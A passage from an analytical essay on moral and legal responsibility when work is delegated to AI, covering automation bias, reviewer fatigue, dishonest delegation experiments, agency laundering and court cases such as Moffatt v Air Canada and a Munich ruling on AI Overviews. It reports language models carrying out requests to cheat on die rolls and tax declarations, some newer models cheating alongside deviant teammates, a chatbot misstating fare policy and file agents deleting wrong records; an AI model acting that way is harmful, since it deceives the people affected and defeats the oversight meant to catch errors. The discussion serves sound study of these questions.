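All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone. Part of the difference may have come from the other group getting good advice on the three cases. Either way, the doctors did not reliably do a supervisor's job of correcting the AI's errors.

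Better design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors worked on a similar set of cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how far to rely on each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Three other language models supplied the ratings behind the traffic light, so part of the supervision had moved from the doctors to other machines.

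A supervisor may also lose the skill she needs. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, growths in the bowel. The clinics then had the tool on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

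The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take other patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, and busier doctors may have been less thorough.

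Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool, but showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed. Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the different results. The researchers planned the Norwegian study's phases in advance, but it had few doctors and used a slightly different measure. Together, the two studies leave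 skill loss possible but unproven, at least over a period of months.

Over several years, the more serious problem may be skills that people never acquire. The current manager can spot a bad deletion because she used to sort the files herself and remembers some of the clients. Her successor, who has only approved the agent's lists, will never have gained that knowledge.

### What a hopeless supervisor is responsible for

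Suppose the company requires the manager's approval for every deletion, gives her ten minutes a day for this, and sends her 4,000 file names. She clicks "approve", and a client loses his records. The company can point out that a human authorised the deletion.

The manager probably has an excuse on Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account. They describe an industrial plant where a machine injured a worker after the safety officers and facility managers failed to put in some crucial safety measures. The people running the plant day to day were involved in the accident, but installing those measures was not their job. The people who should have installed them are indirectly to blame. The manager is in a similar position to the people running the plant if she could not change the list, the time limit or the screen. People may still blame her because she was the last human involved in the decision,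 but being last did not give her any more control.

The excuse is weaker for somebody who approves a single, plainly dangerous command. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have read it, and most of them didn't. The fact that nearly everyone failed doesn't alone excuse them, just as drivers who text are at fault however many others do it. But a driver can put the phone away, while nobody can stay equally alert through hundreds of prompts just by deciding to. A reviewer who could have taken breaks or asked for fewer, more important prompts, but didn't, bears some of the blame. If her employer refused to allow these measures, it bears most of the blame.

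The manager also has a responsibility that does not depend on catching errors. She knows, or soon finds out, that her approvals mean nothing, and she can tell the company. If it then changes nothing, it can no longer claim that it thought the deletions were under review. If she stays silent while the company assures clients that a person checks every deletion, she is helping to mislead them. After a loss, she still owes the clients a truthful account, even if she has to admit that she approved the list without reading it.

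A company can check her reviews without waiting for her to speak up. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that if approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous than the company's policy states. It proposes tracking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. A company can also slip in proposals that contain a serious mistake, block them from taking effect, and see whether reviewers catch them. An office that found in such a test that its manager caught one mistake in seven would know that it could not rely on her approval. If it carried on as before and a client lost his file, the office would be hard to excuse.

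### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sift job applications. According to the *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The duty was postponed and now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

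Clearing out client files would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect the clients in the example. It would apply if the office used the same agent to sift job applications, and having the manager click "approve" would not exempt the office. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in its decisions. Organisations that use such a system must also assign competent people to oversee it.

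The law partly answers the question about the hopeless supervisor by placing the main duties on the developer, who must make oversight possible, and on the organisation that uses the system, which must choose suitable people to supervise it. A developer that provided only a list of 4,000 names would have trouble showing that anyone could oversee the system effectively. This is largely the view of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who also look first to those who set the system up.

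Article 14 is less convincing about human weakness. It requires developers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. But the doctors in Pakistan had just spent 20 hours learning about the limits of AI, and they still failed to catch wrong advice. A reviewer can know that her attention fades after 50 prompts and still miss the dangerous one. Fewer prompts, a readable reason for each decision and a way to undo mistakes would probably help her more than a warning about bias.

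A lot therefore depends on what "effectively" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) mainly concern which systems are high-risk, and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidance. They are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the court judged oversight by its results, a developer would have to show that reviewers catch errors, and planting mistakes would be an obvious way to test this. If it were enough for a trained person to have a button to press, the manager with her 4,000 names might satisfy the law without protecting anyone.

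## How delegating to a machine changes conduct and blame

A reviewer guards against the machine's mistakes, but sometimes the problem starts with the person instructing it. Suppose an office is about to be audited, and the manager would like some old letters of complaint to disappear. She could shred them herself, or ask the clerk to do it and see him realize what she wants. Or she could tell the file agent to "get the client files ready for the audit". If the agent then removes the letters, she has got what she wanted without telling anyone to destroy evidence.

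### The die-roll experiments

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. They used a game that has appeared in hundreds of studies, in which a participant sees a die roll on a screen and reports the number. She earns one cent for each point she reports, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

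In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| Condition | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own report | Reported each roll | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
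| Rules | Wrote down which number to report for each face of the die | Every rule matched the face | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | Chose the set with only true reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Set the dial fully to accuracy | About 15% |

The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that participants in the last three conditions could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated with each kind of instruction, and those who did were honest at almost the same rates as in the first study.

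The 15% figure probably makes people look worse than they are. Only one of the dial's seven notches counted as honest, so a random setting had a 14% chance of being honest, and anyone who chose the middle as a compromise counted as a partial cheat. But random choices can't explain the whole result, because between a third and a half of participants in this condition cheated to the fullest extent, far more than one in seven, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The result also held when the researchers changed the labels at the ends of the dial. The order of the four conditions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

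### What a vague order saves

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call moral cost. People often turn down a dishonest profit because they don't want to look like cheats to themselves or others. A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas one who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out the lies. The program picked reports at random and raised them until the total was high enough.

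This explanation is plausible, but two findings don't fit it well. The researchers did not expect honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, because a dishonest rule is as explicit as a lie. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than telling ten lies in a row. The researchers also found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. The experiments therefore show that people cheat more when they give a machine vaguer instructions, but not that they do so to avoid an unpleasant feeling.

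People took advantage of go-betweens before they had machines to use. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who needed an agent to divide money tended to choose the agents who would give the least away. But it also found that delegating to artificial agents can make people behave better in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation seems to depend a lot on what the instruction lets a person avoid saying.

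The manager's order about the audit works much like the dial. If she had typed "delete the complaints from last year", she would have had to face what she was asking for. The vague wording lets her avoid that, but she should still be blamed if she hoped the agent would delete the complaints. Judging her is harder if she never quite admitted this hope to herself. Even then, she could have asked what the agent was likely to remove, and if she didn't ask because she preferred not to know, her ignorance is a poor excuse.

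### Who carries out a dishonest order

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary sentences, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll game, both for a human agent and for a machine. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as in the rules condition. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

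Another 975 people acted as human agents and could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. When an instruction asked for full cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Many of the human agents gave up money to report honestly. This difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so the wording did not cause the gap.

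A fourth study used a tax declaration instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. The researchers taxed the declared income at 35% and gave the tax to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Human agents complied with 26% of the requests for full cheating and GPT-4 with 61%. In this study, participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

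Replacing clerks with software could therefore more than double the cheating, even if people's requests became no more dishonest. Out of 100 requests for full cheating in the die-roll game, human agents would carry out 42 and GPT-4 would carry out 93. Software also makes delegation cheaper, so people will probably delegate more. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence, which might counteract these effects. The manager's typed order stays in a log, whereas a remark to the clerk might leave no trace.

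The researchers also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning was a statement that misreporting die rolls was not permitted under any circumstances, placed at the end of the user's message. Such a specific warning has little practical use, because a person who wants the machine to cheat will not add it, and a developer cannot write one for every way of cheating.

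The models in these experiments were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or earlier. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest delegation will increase, partly because developers design AI systems to please their users. There seems to be no direct replication with newer models, but a different experiment suggests that how often AI systems cheat now depends heavily on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put seven newer models into teams and measured how often they cheated when a teammate was silent, honest or deviant. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45% of cases with an honest teammate and 98% with a deviant one.

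These results make it doubtful that machines comply with dishonest orders simply because they are machines, though they do not show how the same models would respond to a user who asked them to cheat. Köbis and colleagues suggest that human agents refuse because they find cheating morally uncomfortable, and that machines feel no such discomfort. If that explains the human refusals, something else must restrain a model that never cheats, presumably its training. The office could then get an agent that leaves the complaints alone, but it would have to find out which models do.

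### The vulnerability gap

The clerk might refuse to shred the complaints because he would have to face the clients who wrote them. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think responsibility depends on this sort of exposure. People can hurt one another, and a person who does harm is in turn open to anger, shame and exclusion, a condition Vallor and Vierkant call mutual vulnerability. They describe a "vulnerability gap" with machines, because a machine cannot feel shame and the people behind it are often too distant to face the injured person's anger.

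Some critics think philosophers are wrong to trace the responsibility gap to a lack of control and knowledge. Psychologists have found that people often lack control and knowledge of their own conduct too. Hunger, tiredness and unnoticed prejudice affect their choices, and the reasons they give afterwards may be made up. People still hold one another responsible, so the practice must rest on something else.

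Vallor and Vierkant take their answer from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer. On this view, being a responsible agent is a skill rather than a fixed trait, and people maintain it through the reactions of others. Blaming people for what they did also makes them more careful next time, but only if they can feel the blame.

Their main example is a doctor who misses a diagnosis and leaves a patient permanently disabled. The doctor may not know why she got it wrong, but both she and the patient know that she must answer for it, and the patient's pain may make her check her next guess with a colleague. In a second version, the patient uploads his test results and an AI system returns the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional on a team of engineers and data scientists occasionally checks samples of the system's results. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which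 of them he could hold to account.

The theory helps explain the cheating experiments, because vulnerability can affect people before they act as well as afterwards. The clerk can imagine the client's face, and his manager knows that he can refuse the order or report her. When she gives the order to an agent that cannot be ashamed, she loses a person who might have stopped her, even if nobody ever traces the missing letters.

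One objection is that vulnerability explains why it is useful to hold someone responsible, not whether she is responsible. Suppose the doctor is rich, about to retire and indifferent to what anyone thinks of her. The patient's anger will not improve her, and she has little to lose. But if she missed the diagnosis because she didn't bother to read the test results, she is still to blame. Vallor and Vierkant could answer that she belongs to a practice of holding people responsible that works only because most people, unlike her, are vulnerable. That may be true, but it makes vulnerability a condition for the practice rather than for each responsible person. A philosopher who thinks responsibility depends on control and knowledge could accept everything Vallor and Vierkant say about the gap, and treat it as a problem about getting the responsible people to respond.

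Vallor and Vierkant's own discussion also weakens the link with AI. In a third version of the medical example, the professional invented and built the diagnostic system and runs it alone. She understands its mistake no better than the team did, but she is clearly the one who must answer to the patient. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the trouble comes from the number of people involved, and they grant that corporations and bureaucracies have the same gap. This is close to Llorca Albareda's view that responsibility gaps from AI are older problems about groups. Vallor and Vierkant reply that AI makes things worse by breaking single acts into pieces. An airline agent at a help desk used to be able to phone someone about a stranded passenger. Now she may only be able to read out what the automated system has decided, so the passenger has no fair reason to be angry with the person at the desk.

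Vallor and Vierkant admit that they have identified the problem but only outlined a solution. A doctoral project they supervise, described in Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, is expected to look for one until 2028. A modest step for the office would be to have someone who chose the agent's settings take the calls from clients whose files it loses, which would give her a reason to think about those calls when choosing the settings.

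### Agency laundering

The distance between a decision and the people it harms can arise by accident, but some people create it on purpose. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In agency laundering, somebody mixes her own decision with the workings of a process so that others can't see it was hers. They give five conditions:

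1. She is morally responsible for some area, such as the client files.
2. She makes sure that some process, person or other body has a causal role in what happens there.
3. She suggests, openly or not, that it has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how much she herself caused.
5. She therefore fails to give an adequate account of events for which she is responsible.

In their main example, which involves no technology, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without a fight with the colleagues who teach it. He has the authority to abolish it himself, but he appoints a committee of people who he knows agree with him. When the subject's defenders complain, he tells them that the committee decided. Besides misleading his colleagues, this harms them because they are entitled to ask for his reasons and no longer know that there is anything to ask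 him about.

In a second version, the head also wants to abolish the subject and knows how any committee would vote, but he appoints one because he believes departments should make such decisions democratically. The outcome is the same, and he has still involved another body, but Rubel and colleagues count this as honest delegation because his real reason for setting up the committee is the one he would give if asked.

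The same contrast applies to the office. Suppose the company uses its agent to delete records once the legal period for keeping them has ended, tells clients so, and explains why it chose that rule when they ask. A client who dislikes the rule still knows that the company chose it. The manager who wants the complaints gone before the audit can use the same software and then tell the auditors that "the system does a routine clean-up". That may be true, but it disguises her decision, because the auditors will ask how the clean-up works instead of why she ordered it that week.

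Public bodies can do this too. Houston's school district used scores from a program called EVAAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress, but that is not the same as measuring a teacher's contribution to it, which most studies find has only a small effect on test scores. Each score also depended on all the others, so nobody could recheck one without recalculating them all. The teachers were told that they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish, and the district's claims of reliability drew attention away from its choice to use them. Rubel and colleagues contrast this with *Loomis*, a Wisconsin criminal case in which the judge had seen a computer-generated risk score. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had given independent reasons for the sentence, and it required other judges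 to do the same. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might invent such reasons after seeing the score.

The definition does not settle whether someone can launder her agency without meaning to. This matters because most offices that say "the system decided" are probably not trying to deceive anyone. If the manager sincerely believed that the agent applied a neutral rule, calling her a launderer seems too harsh, although the client gets no better an explanation than if she had lied. It may be best to reserve the accusation for people who know, or prefer not to know, that their explanation omits their own role in the decision.

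Rubel and colleagues add that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be laundering. Their example is a learning toy that knocks over a small child. A manufacturer that says it could not have predicted the accident because machine learning is opaque draws attention to the toy's last movement and away from its own decision to sell something heavy, mobile and unpredictable without enough testing. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company defends itself with Matthias's argument. It does not refute the argument, since a manufacturer that had tested the toy properly would be telling the truth. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether some gaps are real.

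### Whom people blame

Laundering responsibility through a process works only if the audience accepts the process as an explanation. Experiments on blame suggest this depends on whether there is a human to blame instead. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary and a secondary driver shared control of each car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

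If people apply the same pattern to offices, a manager who approves a bad deletion will take some of the blame that would otherwise go to the agent. Blame for a machine matters mainly because of the people behind it. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to excuse both the technology and the car manufacturers. He thinks regulators may need to set safety standards because public anger will put too little pressure on the companies.

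Other experiments found more blame for machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies comparing automated cars with human drivers. People took the difficulty of the situation into account, but they blamed the automated cars more whether or not it was difficult. These results need not conflict with the earlier ones. In the earlier experiments, people divided blame between a human and a machine in the same car, while in these they compared a machine's mistake with a human's. People may readily blame a machine unless they notice a person who could have stepped in.

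People may even blame a person who could not have done much. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) report this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect a driver to stay alert while the car drives and then take over at once when it fails. People are not supposed to judge drivers this way. In an example from *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a careful driver is blameless when her wheel comes off and nobody could have foreseen it. A failure of the automation looks much the same to the driver, but people seem to think that the driver's job was to catch it.

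Blame also depends on who is judging. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian reported in 2024, in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for those of others. A manager who sincerely blames the agent for losing the files may therefore be surprised that her clients blame her, though she would probably blame another manager in the same position.

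People do not seem to hold delegation against others when nothing has gone wrong. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants played games in which a language model sometimes made another player's decisions. Participants were about as generous when that player had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random, and they generally thought it appropriate to delegate openly.

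These experiments give some idea of whom an injured client, a journalist or a juror is likely to blame first. They cannot show who deserves blame, because they measure only how people react.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame when a complicated system fails. This is the person nearest to the failure, who may have had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish's metaphor reverses the roles, because blaming the operator partly shields the system and the company behind it.

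Agency laundering is something a person or company does, while Elish's term "crumple zone" describes where the blame lands, whether or not anyone planned it. The two can occur together, since Rubel and colleagues observe that a company can launder its agency through a human in the loop just as well as through a machine. A company does this when it hires someone to watch a system, gives her no realistic chance of stopping it, and then blames her when the system fails.

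The best-known test of the idea came on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first time an automated car had killed a pedestrian. According to Awad and colleagues, the car's software calculated shortly before the crash that braking was needed, but the car did not brake, and the back-up driver, Rafaela Vasquez, braked too late.

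The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid erratic movements. The company relied on the operator, Vasquez, to brake instead, but the system could not alert her. Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. In its 2019 final report, the board said the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, including its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when they rely on automation.

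Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This looks like a moral crumple zone, since Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was the only person criminally punished. But she was partly to blame, even though Uber behaved badly too. Her main task was to watch the road, and she could have put her phone away. An attentive driver would have had a much better chance of seeing Herzberg in time.

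The case would have been different if she had been watching the road and had simply trusted for a second too long that the car would brake. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* discusses a relevant principle from the legal philosophers Andreas von Hirsch and Andrew Simester. When the state labels somebody a wrongdoer, the label has to be true, and people have a moral right not to receive it if they did nothing wrong. The paper argues that punishing a driver for failing to intervene is legitimate only if one can really expect her to see the danger and prevent it. By that standard, it can be fair to convict a driver for looking at her phone, but not for having ordinary human reactions.

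Vasquez was at fault in the Tempe crash, so the crumple zone there lay mainly in how few consequences everyone else faced. Other people had decided to turn off the emergency braking, not to require the system to sound an alarm, and to have one person watch the road alone for hours. Those decisions made it far more likely that a moment of inattention would kill someone, and the people who made them knew, or should have known, that drivers get bored. Vasquez's fault did not reduce theirs. After finding the driver's mistake, the safety board went on to examine the company. If it hadn't, the public might have learnt little more than that a woman was looking at her phone.

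## How the law assigns the acts of AI systems

The safety board that investigated the Tempe crash could explain what went wrong, but it could not order anyone to pay. Compensation comes mainly through tort law, which lets injured people sue others for harm. Tort law sometimes makes people pay even though they did nothing morally wrong. This would be unjust if the payment were a punishment, but often it only settles who bears a loss that already exists. If a client loses $5,000 because his records have vanished, and neither the company nor the developer has to compensate him, he bears the loss himself, even though he was as blameless as they were and had no say in the decision to use the agent.

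Making careful companies pay can also prevent harm. Suppose the company uses the file agent as carefully as anyone could, but two jobs in 10,000 still cost a client $5,000, an average of $1 per job. If the company has to pay only when it is careless, it pays nothing and will run jobs that save it just 50 cents each. If it has to pay for every loss, it will run only jobs that are worth more than $1 to it. It can also buy insurance and add the premium to its prices, spreading the losses across its clients. These reasons for making the company pay would not justify convicting a careful manager of a crime.

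### Four existing models

Courts usually begin with rules they already have. Four of them could apply to the deleted files, though the details vary between countries.

| Model | Who pays | What the client has to show | Application to the file agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The manufacturer | A defect caused the loss | The developer pays if an agent with no approval step is defective |
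| Negligent use | Whoever used the thing carelessly | The user did not take reasonable care | The company pays if it ignored the manual or kept no backups |
| Employer's liability | The employer | An employee did something wrongful in the course of the job | The company pays as it would for a careless clerk |
| Keeper's liability | The keeper of an animal | The animal was of a dangerous kind, or the keeper knew that this one was dangerous | The company pays if it knew that such agents delete the wrong things |

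A program can run exactly as its developer built it and still be legally defective, because courts can compare its design with alternatives instead of looking for a fault. In Florida, for example, a product can be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. An approval step is an obvious alternative design, even to someone who doesn't understand neural networks.

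The keeper's model is close to Köhler's comparison with guard dogs. At common law, the owner of a dog that had never shown signs of being dangerous was often not liable for its first bite. A company that bought a file agent in 2023 might have argued that it also had no warning, but that argument has become weaker since the deletions at PocketOS and elsewhere.

Employer's liability gives the client the most protection, because the company must pay even if it chose and supervised the clerk carefully. But the company is normally liable only if the clerk did something wrongful, such as acting carelessly. The file agent cannot be careless in the ordinary sense, so a court needs another way to decide whether the deletion was wrongful.

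### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest how a court could decide this, starting from the problem that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. A public figure in the United States who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model generates a false claim that a senator committed a crime, nobody may have known it was false, and the company that runs the model might escape liability because the model has no mind.

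Ayres and Balkin's solution relies on two things courts already do with people. First, they ascribe intentions. Someone who knows that an injury is practically certain to follow from his act counts as having intended it, whatever he actually wanted. Second, they compare conduct with an outside standard. A bad driver is liable even if he did his best, because the court asks what a reasonable driver would have done. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, courts would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, and would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use them.

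Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, the program is never the responsible party. It is a "risky agent", and responsibility falls on its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. They can be liable for what it does for them, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering it to others when a reasonable person would have known it might do harm. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human with an AI should not, in general, lower anyone's duty of care. This rule fills a gap in employer's liability, because a court can ask whether a deletion, for example, would have been careless if a clerk had done it, without asking what the AI was thinking.

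Some rules consider a person's state of mind because people would be afraid to speak if honest mistakes led to liability. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true, but its developer can be frightened. A company that fears lawsuits might make its model refuse to discuss politicians at all, and readers would lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' interests have never protected a speaker who defames somebody with actual malice. This answer seems incomplete, since the malice rule itself benefits listeners by leaving room for honest mistakes.

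Their treatment of defamation also seems to conflict with their rule against lowering the duty of care. They say a language model should be compared to a defectively designed product, not a careless journalist, so its designers must take reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering, testing and updating. Even if they do, the model could still falsely accuse someone of a crime. Replacing a journalist with a model would then lower the standard, because the victim would have no claim against the designers but would probably win a case against a newspaper that printed the same accusation about a private person without checking it.

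### Whose words a chatbot produces

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while looking for a flight. It told him he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the airline's website gave the real policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* explains that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave him false information through the chatbot, and he lost money by relying on it.

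Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal remarked that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's, although Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, attributes them to the airline. The argument was weak even without that implication, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their human representatives tell customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

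*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* was a small claim, and other courts do not have to follow the decision. Hedley (2024), a lawyer who circulated the text to colleagues, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision gives little idea of how much care would have been enough, partly because the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

A German ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, explains its reasons in much more detail. The Munich Regional Court gave judgment on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about the summaries shown when someone searched for their online shop by name and accepted Google's suggestion to add the German word for "scam". One summary began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices, then listed the supposed tricks and advised readers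 what to do. The summary's first source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

German law treats a search engine that merely lists other people's pages as an indirect contributor to any harm. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, explains that such a search engine has to act only after someone has told it of a manifest violation. A Munich court (LG München I, 2026) put Google in the stricter category of those who cause the harm directly, because Google's AI summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

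Google objected that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if others could find out that it is false. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everybody had to check them. Sparrow and Flenady hold that somebody has to vouch for a machine's output, and the court in effect treated Google as having vouched for the summaries.

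The court also pointed out that the publishers might otherwise have no adequate remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims, and Google would not have to act unless the falsehood was obvious. This reverses Matthias's reasoning, because the court treated the prospect of a gap as a reason to hold somebody liable. That is a reasonable argument for assigning liability but a poor one for assigning blame, because the lack of another culprit does not make a person guilty.

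The ruling is narrower than some commentary suggests. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, but such an order does not require fault under German law, and the court did not award damages. Google had received complaints before the case, and the court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno lists three related decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose view will carry more weight than the Munich court's.

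### Dividing fault by numbers

A jury in Miami had to divide the fault between a person and a machine's maker, which neither of those decisions required. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

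In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Tesla on Trial*, a case-tracking website, puts McGee's share at 67% and the total compensation at $129 million. Tesla's third of that is about $42.6 million, which matches the sum of the $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and the $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the victims.

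Zimmerman says that responsibility is not divided into shares like a pie, but compensation has to be, because the victims cannot collect the same $129 million twice. A jury that thought McGee and Tesla were each fully answerable for the crash would still have had to assign them percentages that add up to 100. The percentages are best read as a judgement about how to divide the compensation. Nobody can check the 33% against a measurement in the way Hu and colleagues hope to check a party's contribution.

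The plaintiffs said the car lacked a lock that would have kept Autopilot from working on that road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla replied that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system. The groups also argued that braking for objects beside the road would make cars stop for nonexistent threats, and that a manufacturer is not the insurer of everyone its product injures.

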